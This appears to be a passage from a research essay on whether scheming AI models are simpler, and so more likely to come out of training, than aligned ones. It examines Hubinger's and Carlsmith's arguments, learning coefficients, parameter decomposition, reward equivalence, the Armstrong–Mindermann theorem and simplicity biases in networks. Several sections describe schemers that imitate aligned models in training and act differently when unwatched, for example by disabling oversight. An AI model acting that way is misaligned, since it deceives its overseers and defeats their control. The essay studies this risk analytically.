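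If the description is not counted toward the schemer's complexity, the schemer is 992 bits simpler than the other model. If both models already have the description in their world models, the schemer is 4 bits simpler, and if the description is counted once for each model, the schemer is 8 bits more complex. A schemer that also stored its own pointer to the objective, instead of working out at each step what to aim for, would be another 12 bits more complex in every row.

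The objection removes the very large savings but does not eliminate Hubinger's argument, because his corrigibly aligned model already uses a pointer. The argument then depends on how many bits a pointer takes compared with a simple long-term goal. Hubinger and colleagues accept that it works only if the pointer takes many more. Kirk expects the two to take about the same number, because both would refer to concepts the model already has.

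Kirk also questions whether the world model and the optimization procedure can be held equal. An aligned model might do well in training with less knowledge and shorter plans than a schemer needs, and so appear earlier. Steven Byrnes answers a similar point in a discussion of Belrose and Pope's post *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). He agrees that a network chosen at random is unlikely to be able to deceive and plan far ahead. But anyone who asks what a powerful AI will want has already assumed that training produced these abilities, so their complexity no longer counts against the schemer. This is a fair use of conditional complexity if the question is about very capable systems. It doesn't rule out the possibility that training settles on an aligned goal before those abilities develop and then keeps it.

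### What other measures do with parts

If someone divides a network's weights into any two groups, the groups' weight counts add up to the network's weight count, and their squared weight norms add up to the network's squared weight norm, even when the groups interact. But this only helps once someone has decided which weights belong to the goal.

The learning coefficient λ adds up when the loss does. Suppose the weights form two separate groups, u and v, and the loss is L₁(u) + L₂(v), where neither term can go below zero. If the total is below ε, both terms are below ε. If both terms are below ε/2, the total is below ε. The volumes of the good regions therefore satisfy

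V₁(ε/2) · V₂(ε/2) ≤ V(ε) ≤ V₁(ε) · V₂(ε)

Apart from logarithmic factors, V₁ shrinks in proportion to ε^λ₁ and V₂ in proportion to ε^λ₂. Both limits then shrink in proportion to ε^(λ₁+λ₂), so λ = λ₁ + λ₂.

Mathematicians call this quantity the real log canonical threshold. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, gives the example x² + y² + z², whose threshold is 3/2, or 1/2 for each variable. For complex variables, the corresponding sum cannot exceed 1, according to *Which powers of holomorphic functions are integrable?* (2008), but that limit doesn't apply to networks because their weights are real.

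When parts of a network work together, the sum of their separate λ values can be too high or too low. Take the network abx with the loss (ab − 1)². Each weight has λ = 1/2 when the other is fixed at 1, but the pair also has λ = 1/2, so adding the parts gives twice the true value. Now change the target to zero, so that the loss is (ab)², and look at the point a = b = 0. Moving either weight alone never changes the loss, so each has λ = 0, but the pair has λ = 1/2. A goal that reads concepts from the world model resembles this network more than it resembles two separate groups of weights, because the effect of each part depends on the other.

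Prior mass has an exact chain rule, as Bailie notes of probabilities in general. Let P(W) be the prior mass of networks with a certain world model, and P(G | W) the share of those networks that also have goal G. Then

−log₂ P(W and G) = −log₂ P(W) − log₂ P(G | W)

This approach has no error term and does not require the goal to have its own weights. However, it needs a precise definition of which networks have a given world model, and changing the definition can change how the goals rank. Suppose a loose definition includes 10,000 equally probable networks, of which 40 have goal A and 20 have goal B. A stricter definition includes only 1,000 of them, of which 5 have goal A and 10 have goal B. Goal A is then twice as probable as goal B under the loose definition but half as probable under the strict one.

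If simplicity is measured by prior mass, it may be better not to count the goal's complexity separately. One can instead compare the total prior mass of networks that have goal A and do well in training with the total for networks that have goal B and do well in training. These totals account for the complexity of the whole network, so they include any complexity that a simpler goal adds elsewhere. This achieves what separate counting was meant to achieve, and the only remaining difficulty of definition is what it means for a network to have goal A.

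### Is there a goal inside to count?

Belrose and Pope deny that future AIs will have the kind of goal that Hubinger's sum describes. Carlsmith had written of a "goal slot" with replaceable contents and a "goal-achieving engine" that would smoothly pursue whatever the slot contained. Belrose and Pope prefer goal reductionism to what they call goal realism, the view that goals are more fundamental than behavior. Under goal reductionism, a network learns many habits that different situations trigger, and people may or may not find it useful to summarize those habits as a goal. If Belrose and Pope are right, C(goal) may not refer to anything in the network.

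Part of their case against goal slots is that they are inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge's argument that a fully general engine has to keep information that its current goal doesn't need. For example, an engine that could collect coins, avoid them or stack them needs knowledge that an agent trained only to collect coins doesn't. They add that training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from separately trained modules.

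This argument is persuasive for narrow tasks, but weaker for a system that faces thousands of different tasks, where one general planner may take less space than a separate set of habits for each. Training a system as a whole can also produce distinct parts, just as evolution selected animals as whole organisms and they have hearts and livers. So the argument makes a separate component for the goal less likely by default, but doesn't show that capable systems won't have one. Reductionism also allows us to explain a goal in terms of an internal mechanism instead of behavior.

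Belrose and Pope also argue that a goal slot might not contain the system's goal. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N operation plans, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's explicit objective is the classifier's score, but its behavior depends just as much on which plans the language model tends to propose. If N is enormous, the winning plan will probably be one that fools the classifier, such as telling staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate.

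Training would correct that failure if the system lost reward for never operating. The example would still be a problem for a measure of simplicity, because the classifier's complexity is not the complexity of what the whole system pursues. Two systems with the same classifier but different proposal models could behave as though they had different goals. There may also be more than one way to divide a system into a goal and a planner, since different goal-planner pairs can produce identical behavior.

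Byrnes defends the goal slot by suggesting that its contents could add almost nothing to the program's length. "The goal is" is a shorter string than "The goal is helpfulness", and a program that stops at "is" could read whatever random bits come next in memory and pursue those. Each particular goal would still be improbable, but having some goal or other would take few bits to specify. Schemers as a group could then have a large share of the prior probability even if no single schemer's goal is simpler than the saint's. This supports the counting argument, which Carlsmith separates from the simplicity argument. Byrnes's suggestion also assumes an engine that can use arbitrary contents as a goal, which Belrose and Pope think would take too many resources.

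### Measuring one component at a time

The dispute is partly empirical, because researchers can look for separate parts inside trained networks. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), Wang, Hoogland and colleagues measured λ separately for each of the 16 attention heads in a two-layer language model, holding all the other weights at their trained values. An attention head is a part of a Transformer that carries information from earlier words to later ones.

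The estimates agreed well with what the heads did. In the second layer, heads that followed a simple rule, such as matching brackets or continuing a repeated sequence, tended to have lower values than heads that had memorized many common phrases. The researchers could also change the texts used for the estimates. Two heads that continued repeated sequences had nearly identical values on general text, but one had a clearly higher value on computer code. Tests in which the researchers disabled each head supported the interpretation that this head was partly specialized for code. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values. Even for much simpler networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives upper limits instead of exact values.

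Measuring a goal's complexity with the rest of the network held fixed would not give the amount that the goal adds to the total, even though this seems the right way to measure its complexity given the world model. The same procedure gave 1/2 for each weight of the network abx, when the pair together also had 1/2. In a comparison between two networks, the weights held fixed would also have different values in each. The researcher must also choose the component beforehand, which is possible for attention heads because the architecture defines them, but nobody knows in advance which weights hold a goal.

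### Letting the network determine its parts

Parameter decomposition tries to find a network's components without choosing them beforehand. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the set of components that gives the shortest total description of its behavior per data point. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses smaller components and tests them by removing some at random. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a full language model with 67 million weights.

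1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Each subcomponent is the product of two lists of numbers.
2. Train a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Weaken or remove the unimportant subcomponents in many combinations, some random and some chosen to do as much damage as possible. Adjust the decomposition so that the model's output changes little.
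4. Penalize decompositions that need many subcomponents at each position, or whose subcomponents are important on many inputs.

The method produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, of which the model used 205 on average at each position in a text. Many had recognizable functions. Bushnaq and colleagues traced how groups of them predicted pronouns and closing brackets, and changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing one subcomponent by hand. In the attention layers, subcomponents typically extended across several heads, which suggests that heads are not always the right units to score.

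The separation is far from complete. When the researchers weakened supposedly unimportant subcomponents at random, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Weakening the most damaging combinations they could find changed the output drastically. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can exploit tiny interference from parts that hardly matter, but they don't know how much robustness is enough.

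Suppose someone found that a goal consisted of five subcomponents. Naming five out of 10,000 takes about 60 bits. Writing them out takes far more, because a single subcomponent in one of this model's larger matrices contains 3,840 numbers, and five contain 19,200. Which figure measures the goal's complexity depends on whether the rest of the network would have contained those subcomponents anyway. The same choice arises between pointing at a concept and storing it. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is, and they call developing one an open problem.

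A goal may also be especially hard for this method to isolate. The method separates mechanisms largely by finding inputs on which the network uses one but not another. Bracket matching is easy to separate because most text doesn't need it. But a goal that guided every action would matter on every input, as would any planning machinery the network always uses, so the data would give little evidence of where one ends and the other begins. Inputs on which the network stops pursuing the goal, or pursues a different one, would help, but there might not be any for a model with a single stable goal.

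## How should a measure treat different goals that produce the same behavior?

One goal can be described in many ways that lead to exactly the same actions. A measure that scores each description separately will give that goal many complexity scores. But a measure that gives one score to all goals that produce the same behavior may treat goals as the same when people have good reason to distinguish them. The clearest cases come from reinforcement learning, where a goal can be written as a reward function and researchers have proved which changes to that function don't affect behavior.

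### Rewards that differ only on paper

A reward function R(s, a, s') assigns a number to moving from state s to state s' by action a. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps in the future multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Doubling every reward doubles every return, so the same actions maximize expected return.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a second change, potential shaping, is also harmless. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number (zero for states where the task ends), and define

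R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The number that R' adds when the agent enters a state cancels the number it subtracts when the agent leaves. Over a whole history, only −Φ of the starting state remains, and the agent can't influence that.

Suppose an agent starts in room A, and a coin worth 1 lies beyond room B. With γ = 0.9, going straight to the coin has a return of 0.9, and wasting one step in A first has a return of 0.81. Let Φ be 5 for A, −2 for B and 0 at the coin. The agent now earns −6.8 for moving from A to B, 3 for moving from B to the coin, and −0.5 for wasting a step in A. The two returns become −4.1 and −4.19. Both have fallen by 5, so the agent still prefers the direct route by 0.09.

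Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added term can change the best policy in some environment. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where we already know something about how the environment behaves.

Φ can be as complicated as anyone likes. If an environment has 1,000 states and Φ gives each of them an arbitrary 20-bit number, writing down R' takes about 20,000 bits more than writing down R. The agent's goal is the same in both cases. Someone could therefore make "collect coins" look more complex than any rival goal without changing the agent's actions.

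### Which rewards can behavior identify?

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much of a reward function an observer could recover from unlimited data of various kinds. Perfect behavior shows only which actions are best, so many different reward functions fit it. Imperfect behavior can reveal more. A Boltzmann-rational agent sometimes chooses worse actions, but it makes a mistake less often the more reward it would lose. If the observer knows how noisy the agent is, they can use the frequency of each mistake to work out how much reward the agent loses by it, and therefore the scale of the rewards.

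This observer still cannot detect two kinds of change, potential shaping and S'-redistribution. S'-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. For example, suppose a lever drops a coin or a token with equal probability. The lever is worth 1 on average whether the reward is 1 for either outcome, or 2 for the coin and 0 for the token. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies in a given environment identically if and only if they differ by some combination of shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

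Rewards that are equivalent in the training environment can produce different behavior in deployment. Suppose the lever later drops a coin 90% of the time, and some other action is worth 1.5 under both rewards. Under the first reward, the lever is still worth 1, so the agent takes the other action. Under the second, the lever is now worth 1.8, so the agent pulls it. Skalse and colleagues show that wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, a reward that was equivalent in training can assign any expected value to an action. A measure meant to predict behavior after training can safely merge rewards that differ by shaping or scaling, provided the discount stays the same, but it should keep rewards that differ by redistribution separate.

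Skalse and Abate prove that a preference for simple rewards does not help pick out the right one if it has to work for every possible true reward. When two rewards produce the same data, a fixed rule chooses the same answer whichever is true, so it is wrong at least once if the difference matters. Working for every possible reward is a demanding standard, and a rule could still be right most of the time if simple rewards are more common, but the simplicity argument has to establish that this is true of training.

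### The shortest description or all of them?

Once we have decided which descriptions belong to one goal, we need a single score for them. We can use the length of the shortest description. Alternatively, we can give each description of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), add up the weights, and take the negative base-2 logarithm of the total.

The rules can disagree. Suppose goal A has a single description of 10 bits and goal B has eight descriptions of 12 bits each.

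| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest description | 10 bits | 12 bits |
| Summed weight | 1/1,024 | 8/4,096 = 1/512 |
| Complexity from the summed weight | 10 bits | 9 bits |

By the first rule, A is four times as probable as B. By the second, B is twice as probable as A.

For programs that print a given string, the two rules differ by at most a constant, by the coding theorem. But the constant depends on the language, and in this example a difference of three bits is enough to reverse the ranking.

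Summing over all of a goal's descriptions is the better rule for predicting training. If training could reach a goal by eight routes, the probability that it does so is the total for all eight, so counting only the shortest gives too low a figure. Prior mass already adds up in this way. But the sum's accuracy depends on the list of descriptions. Eight ways of writing B in Python may correspond to one arrangement of weights, in which case counting all eight is a mistake.

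One practical advantage of the shortest-description rule is that we don't have to search the whole group. Skalse and Abate show how to turn every reward in a group into the same standard form. They choose a fixed policy, such as acting at random, and replace each reward with the amount by which an action beats that policy on average. Shaping and redistribution leave this amount unchanged, and dividing by its overall size removes the scale. If the environment is given, a short program can do this starting from any member of the group, so the standard form's description is longer than the shortest member's by at most the length of that program. But even a 100-bit program would leave too much uncertainty to compare goals that differ by 12 bits.

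### The Armstrong–Mindermann theorem

Shaping changes a reward without changing what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a worse ambiguity, where goals with nothing in common fit the same behavior equally well. They suppose that an observer knows a human's complete policy π, including what the human would do in situations that never arise. The observer wants to split π into a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the human's skill, bias and error. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behavior if p(R) = π.

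Without further assumptions, every reward function is possible. For any R at all, there is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. The usual remedy would be to prefer the simplest compatible pair, measured by Kolmogorov complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails, because three absurd pairs are among the simplest:

- **The indifferent planner.** The human wants nothing, since R is zero everywhere, and follows π regardless.
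- **The greedy planner.** The human gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- **The anti-greedy planner.** The human gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Every pair, including the one we would consider correct, has a fourth rival. The negated planner −p does with any reward what p would do with its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. For example, a person who loves coins and pursues them well behaves exactly like one who hates coins and always does the opposite of what would achieve their goals.

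The proof holds only for reasonable description languages, which Armstrong and Mindermann define using four operations. Three of them turn any compatible pair into one of the absurd pairs, and the fourth negates the pair. A language is "c-reasonable" if none of these operations ever adds more than c bits to a pair's complexity.

1. Let (p, R) be the simplest pair compatible with π, and let its complexity be m bits.
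2. Applying p to R gives π.
3. Each absurd pair needs only π and a few fixed instructions, such as "return this policy whatever the reward".
4. In a c-reasonable language, each absurd pair therefore takes at most m + c bits.
5. Negating a pair twice restores it, so a pair and its negation can differ by at most c bits in either direction.

This shows that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as any compatible pair can be, but not that they are simpler than the correct one. To argue that, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any pair matching human judgments about rationality is much more complex than the minimum. They point out that such a pair must specify every human bias in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, across cultures and even with their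 own earlier answers, and centuries of effort have produced no simple method for inferring preferences from behavior.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Some planner connects any reward with any policy | Proved |
| The absurd pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
| A pair and its negation are within c bits of each other | Proved for c-reasonable languages |
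| Ordinary languages are c-reasonable for a small c | Argued, because each operation is a short program |
| The correct pair is well above the minimum | Conjectured |

The conjecture is the weak point. The correct pair is surely complicated, but so is human behavior, and the conjecture depends on which has the shorter program. Perhaps the shortest program that produces π specifies the correct planner and reward, then applies the planner to the reward. Each absurd pair would then have to contain the correct pair to produce π, which would make it slightly longer. The shortest program for the behavior would already include the information about biases. Nobody has shown that this is so for humans, but the arguments for the conjecture don't rule it out.

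The negated pair example holds despite this objection, but two goals within c bits of each other can differ in simplicity. If c is 10, one could be up to 1,024 times as probable as the other under a prior in which each extra bit halves the probability. The theorem limits how far simplicity can favor loving coins over hating them, but which one simplicity favors depends on details of the language, such as whether looking for a maximum takes fewer symbols than looking for a minimum.

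Penalizing running time doesn't help much. The indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it has to run the policy once for every available action, but with 64 actions this adds only 6 bits under Levin's Kt. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that even this penalty nearly disappears if the planner can read the reward's source code and take a shortcut. They also reject requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, because someone could use the indifferent planner in half of all situations and the greedy one in the other half to divide the complexity between planner and reward as needed.

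### What does access to the internals change?

The theorem applies equally to humans and to neural networks whose output on every input is known. So no measure computed from outputs alone can distinguish a network's goal from the opposite goal combined with a tendency to act against it. But researchers can also read a network's weights, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can't look inside a human brain.

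An appendix illustrates the difference with a hand of poker. Alice holds a strong hand, and Bob has been betting confidently. If Alice wants money and judges from the cards that she is probably ahead, she calls. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him and judges from his confidence that he is probably ahead, she also calls. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand. Two short programs for Alice show the difference, because one estimates the chance of winning from the cards and the other from Bob's behavior.

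Watching Alice play other hands would also help, such as one where she knew what Bob held. Reading the program makes this unnecessary, but only if variables with names like "cards" and "win" mean what they seem to mean. The numbers inside a network have no names. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether even a perfect model of a brain would be useless without a function that takes a snapshot of the model and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases. A network's weights are a perfect model of the network, so the same question applies to networks.

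Internal evidence can count against the three absurd pairs. If a network represents coins, predicts several moves ahead and chooses the moves that lead to coins, it is hard to argue that it wants nothing or looks only one step ahead. The negated pair is harder to exclude. One network may compute a value for each plan and choose the plan with the highest value, while another computes a cost and chooses the plan with the lowest. We can turn the first network into the second just by reversing the sign of one internal number and of the weights that read it. We can find that number by inspecting the network, but we can't determine by inspection whether to call it a value or a cost.

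A convention can settle this. If a goal is whatever determines which outcomes a system steers toward, both networks have the goal of getting coins, and "hates coins but plans backward" is an odd description of that goal. The negated pair then belongs in the same group as the original, as a shaped reward does. This seems right for a network that reliably gets coins, but it works less well for agents that often fail, because the outcomes they reach are a poor guide to what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such conventions normative assumptions, and hold that people who agree about each other's preferences must share some assumptions of this kind that they didn't learn from observation.

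### Three strengths of equivalence

Two goals, or two networks, can be equivalent in a weaker or stronger sense, and the sense a measure uses affects which motivations it can compare.

| Equivalent if they have | What this merges | What one needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The same behavior on the training data | Schemers and the models they imitate | The training data |
| The same behavior on all inputs | Opposite goals that always act alike | All inputs, including ones nobody can produce in a test |
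| The same mechanism | Only different ways of writing one mechanism | A theory of what a mechanism is |

Identical behavior on the training data is the easiest kind of sameness to check but the least useful here, because it puts a training saint and a schemer that imitates it perfectly during training in one group. The shortest-description rule then gives them a single score, and summing the probabilities in the group gives the total for everything that fits the data. Neither answers the original question of how training divides probability within the group, including how much goes to schemers.

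If two networks count as the same only when they behave the same on all inputs, then the saint and the schemer differ if some input would make them act differently, such as a real opportunity to disable oversight. They count as different even if nobody ever finds that input, but telling which network is which requires finding it or reasoning about it correctly.

As long as nobody changes them, two networks that give the same output on every input will do the same good or harm wherever anyone deploys them, so a measure doesn't need to distinguish between them. But developers often continue training a model after its first release, and networks that compute the same function can diverge when training resumes. If a system really did consist of a hatred of coins and a planner that works backward, training that repaired the planner would make the system effective at acting on that hatred.

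Comparing the mechanisms inside networks would separate different goals that produce the same behavior. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, offer a way to test whether two networks share a mechanism without first working out what either mechanism is. They count two explanations of a network's workings as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. To apply this principle, they alter parts of a network that don't affect its performance on a task, which yields many variants with the same mechanism. They then check whether a second network's internal activity resembles the first's about as closely as the variants' does, and give the result as a score from 0 to 1.

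In their first experiment, the task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it by hand, four that sort the list and two that count, and built 100 Transformers for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs hardly distinguished them, but their internal activity did. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm had high scores, pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01.

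The test also gave sensible results on trained language models. Earlier research had found that the Pythia and GPT-2 families use different circuits to work out which of two people in a sentence receives an object. On this task, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, and 0.13 between the two families.

The middle score of 0.43 leaves open whether sorting upward and sorting downward count as the same mechanism, since they do for some purposes and not for others. Sun and Toneva make equivalence depend on a chosen level of abstraction, because a definition without one has pathological results. They also say that there is no precise notion of a valid interpretation, and cite a proof by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. For goals, the level of abstraction would determine whether "coins"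 and "coins, found by a different search method" count as one entry or two, which changes the score under the summing rule.

Some measures are sensitive to how a program produces its output without requiring a theory of how it does so. *Programs as Singularities* shows that two algorithms with identical outputs can have different geometry around them in the space of slightly faulty programs, because errors in the code affect them differently. Bayesian learning can then favor one over the other, even though no data distinguish their predictions. In one worked example, a small Turing machine checks whether a string contains the letter A. A single entry of its code can be wrong in 30 ways, each of which gives a direction in the space of faulty programs. When the machine runs for two steps on strings of one or two letters, the loss curves upward in only four independent directions. The paper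 argues that such patterns reflect a program's internal structure, but it supports this only with examples, because there is no general formal definition of internal structure to test the claim against.

Different goals that produce the same behavior complicate the requirement that a measure ignore how a network's weights are written. Rescaling two layers so that the changes cancel leaves both the function and the mechanism unchanged, so it shouldn't affect the score. But some weight settings compute the same function by different mechanisms, and a measure that depends only on the function must score them equally. Comparing opposite goals that produce the same behavior therefore requires a measure that also depends on the mechanism, and a rule for which changes to the weights preserve the mechanism.

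### Counting the weights that match on every input

Sameness on all inputs can at least be measured exactly, and there is a theorem about the measure. In *From SLT to AIT*, Bushnaq proves a bound on the errors of a learner that starts with a uniform prior over some region of a network's weights. The learner predicts a series of yes-or-no labels, and its error on each is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. The bound holds even when new inputs are unlike the old ones.

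1. Choose any reference network w* and a tolerance ε. Consider all the weight settings whose log-probabilities stay within ε of those of w* on every possible input. Let s be the share of the region that they fill.
2. Over n labels, each of these networks gives the correct series at least 2^(−nε) times the probability that w* gives it.
3. The learner's probability for the whole series is the average over all the networks in the region. Ignoring the networks that don't match w* can only lower this average, so the learner's probability is at least s · 2^(−nε) times that of w*.
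4. Taking negative logarithms turns this into a statement about errors:

learner's total error ≤ total error of w* + nε + C(w*, ε), where C(w*, ε) = −log₂ s

The last term is the complexity of w* in bits. For instance, if C is 10,000 bits at ε = 0.001, over a million labels the learner does at most 11,000 bits worse than w*, or 0.011 bits per label. The result holds for every reference network at once, so the learner does nearly as well as any accurate network that fills a large enough share of the space. The same argument works for other priors, such as a bell curve.

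C resembles the volume behind the learning coefficient λ, which contains weights whose average error is low on the training distribution. The volume for C instead contains weights that stay close to the reference network on each input separately, including inputs that were not in the training data. The standard theory also shrinks the tolerance as the amount of data grows, while Bushnaq leaves it as a free parameter. These differences come from dropping the assumption that future inputs resemble past ones.

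For example, a network with two weights, a and c, might output ax + cz. In training, x is always 1, z is always 0, and the correct output is 1. One other input, x = 0 and z = 1, occurs only when nobody is watching. If a = 1, the network is correct in training whether c is 0 or 1. When unwatched, it does nothing (outputs 0) if c = 0 and acts (outputs 1) if c = 1.

The training loss is (a − 1)², which doesn't involve c, so λ is 1/2 for both networks. The networks get different scores if we instead count the weights that match each one to within 0.1 on both inputs. If the starting values of a and c are drawn from a standard normal distribution, the network that does nothing has a complexity of 8.0 bits and the network that acts has 8.7. The difference comes entirely from c, because starting weights are more often near 0 than near 1. A measure based on all inputs can therefore rank one network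 as simpler than another even when both have the same training loss.

Bushnaq leaves open how to estimate C for real networks. It may shrink with ε according to an exponent like λ, and the sampling methods for λ may carry over, but nobody has shown either. Since fewer weights match a network on all inputs than on the training inputs, such an exponent would presumably be at least as large as λ. Including every conceivable input also makes C larger than necessary. Bushnaq notes that one can leave out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness. For schemers, this would mean deciding in advance which opportunities to seize power are realistic, because those inputs must be kept.

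The bound gives less protection against scheming than its generality suggests. It limits the learner's total error, and a single disastrous choice adds very little to that total. Giving the right answer a probability of only one in a thousand adds about 10 bits, so a bound of 10,000 bits allows a thousand such failures. The learner also sees the correct label after each prediction and can revise its beliefs, but this helps little if the first failure is irreversible.

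## Does the measure track what training favors?

Ranking goals by the number of letters in their English names gives the same order however anyone rewrites the network's weights. But nobody would expect gradient descent to favor goals with short names, so the ranking doesn't help predict which goal training produces. The opposite fault, which is harder to notice, is to define "simpler" as "more probable before training". Simple goals then start out more probable by definition, so their simplicity can't explain why they are more probable.

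A measure is useful only if we can apply it without already knowing what training favors, and if we have evidence that training favors what it ranks as simple.

### Simplicity by definition

In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith uses "trivial simplicity" for calling a hypothesis simple because it is probable. His example is a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" starts at about 50%, so it needs only one bit of evidence. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" starts much lower and needs more. Calling the first hypothesis simpler only restates that it is more probable. Occam's razor makes a real claim, that hypotheses which are simple in a sense independent of their probability are more likely to be true.

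Carlsmith suspects that some people who call schemers' goals simple mean only that such goals are common, so training needs little work to land on one. This restates the counting argument. In the same sense, it is "simpler" for the molecules in a box of gas to be spread evenly than to all be in one corner.

Prior mass has this problem when someone uses it to define simplicity, because the complexity −log₂ P(f) of a function f is just its probability on another scale. We could still use the measure to predict which goal a network will have if we could estimate the prior mass of the networks with each goal, and if training followed the prior. But we could not conclude that wanting coins forever is more probable just because "collect coins" is shorter code than "collect coins until the episode ends". We would also need evidence that goals with shorter code tend to have more prior mass.

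### A bound that holds for every distribution

A theorem known as the Levin bound seems to supply the connection. For a function f with prior mass P(f) and Kolmogorov complexity K(f),

P(f) ≤ 2^(−K(f) + c)

where c depends on the architecture and the distribution of the starting weights but not on f. The proof is short.

1. Let c be roughly the length of a program that computes the probability of every function the network can express.
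2. Given those probabilities, a standard code assigns each function f a label of about −log₂ P(f) bits, so that probable functions get short labels.
3. The program followed by the label is a complete description of f. Hence K(f) ≤ c − log₂ P(f).
4. Rearranging gives the bound.

Carlsmith found a summary of this argument "fairly vacuous" because it works for any distribution. The code gives functions short labels because they are probable, and the short labels are what make them count as simple. He adds that he does not yet see how the argument is non-trivial, though Mingard, one of the researchers who apply the bound to networks, thinks it is.

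The constant c explains both reactions. Suppose a distribution gives half its probability to one arbitrary string of a million digits. Any program that computes this distribution must contain the string, so c is at least about a million and the bound permits the high probability. An architecture with a short description has a much smaller c, so it cannot favor any particular function that takes a million bits to describe. But the bound does not help with small differences in description length. If c is 1,000 bits and two functions take 40 and 52 bits, the bound limits their probabilities to 2^960 and 2^948. Both limits are above 1, so they don't restrict either probability.

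A similar circularity affects an attempt to justify Occam's razor through Solomonoff prediction, which gives short programs more weight. The argument is that Solomonoff's predictors prefer compressible data and converge on the truth whenever some computable process generates the data, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) restates both premises using a theorem of Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, which shows that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors with a computably approximable prior spread over all hypotheses of a certain computable kind. The argument therefore establishes only that predictors which assume a computable source do well when the source is computable. Bayesian predictors over any other countable set of hypotheses do equally well when the truth is in their set, whether or not anyone would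 call those hypotheses simple.

### Simple functions in random networks

The better evidence comes from experiments on Boolean functions, which take a list of zeros and ones and return a zero or a one. With seven inputs there are 128 possible lists, so we can write each function as a string of 128 digits, and there are 2^128 functions, or about 3 × 10^38. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis drew random weights for networks of relu units and found that the probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose. The distribution they drew the weights from made little difference.

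Those experiments could not show that the bias matters for learning, because the researchers had no way to change it much while keeping the same kind of network. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found a way in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* They used networks with ten layers of 40 units and a different activation function, tanh, for which drawing the starting weights from a wider bell curve weakens the bias toward simple functions.

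They drew weights 100 million times and recorded which function each network computed. To score a function's complexity they used a measure based on Lempel–Ziv compression, the method behind many file compressors, which gives low scores to strings that repeat themselves. The measure takes no account of networks, so any agreement with prior mass is a discovery and not a matter of definition. The agreement took the form

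P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(f) + b)

where K̃ is the compression-based complexity and a and b are constants.

The researchers then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one of them at random does no better than chance on the test inputs. Networks whose weights started with a standard deviation of 1 did well when the target function was simple. Networks whose weights started with a standard deviation of 8 did much worse on the same targets, and typically learned functions more complex than the target. When the target was very complex, both kinds did badly.

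The wide distribution still favored individual simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If each has probability 2^(−K), every level of complexity has about the same total probability. If each has probability 2^(−K/2), the total at complexity 100 is about a million times the total at complexity 60. A prior can therefore give every simple function a higher probability than every complex one and still usually produce a complex one. Similarly, the single most probable goal could belong to a training saint while schemers are more probable as a group, or the reverse.

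These results are good evidence that one independent measure tracks prior mass, at least for small networks, but weaker evidence about close comparisons. The probabilities of the functions span about 38 orders of magnitude, or 126 bits, so the overall trend can be real even if the measure puts many pairs of functions 12 bits apart in the wrong order. Other complexity measures gave similar results, which makes the finding more robust but leaves open which measure to trust when two disagree about a pair of goals. Skalse makes this point in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, and guesses that fully connected networks favor functions that a small circuit of logic gates can compute.

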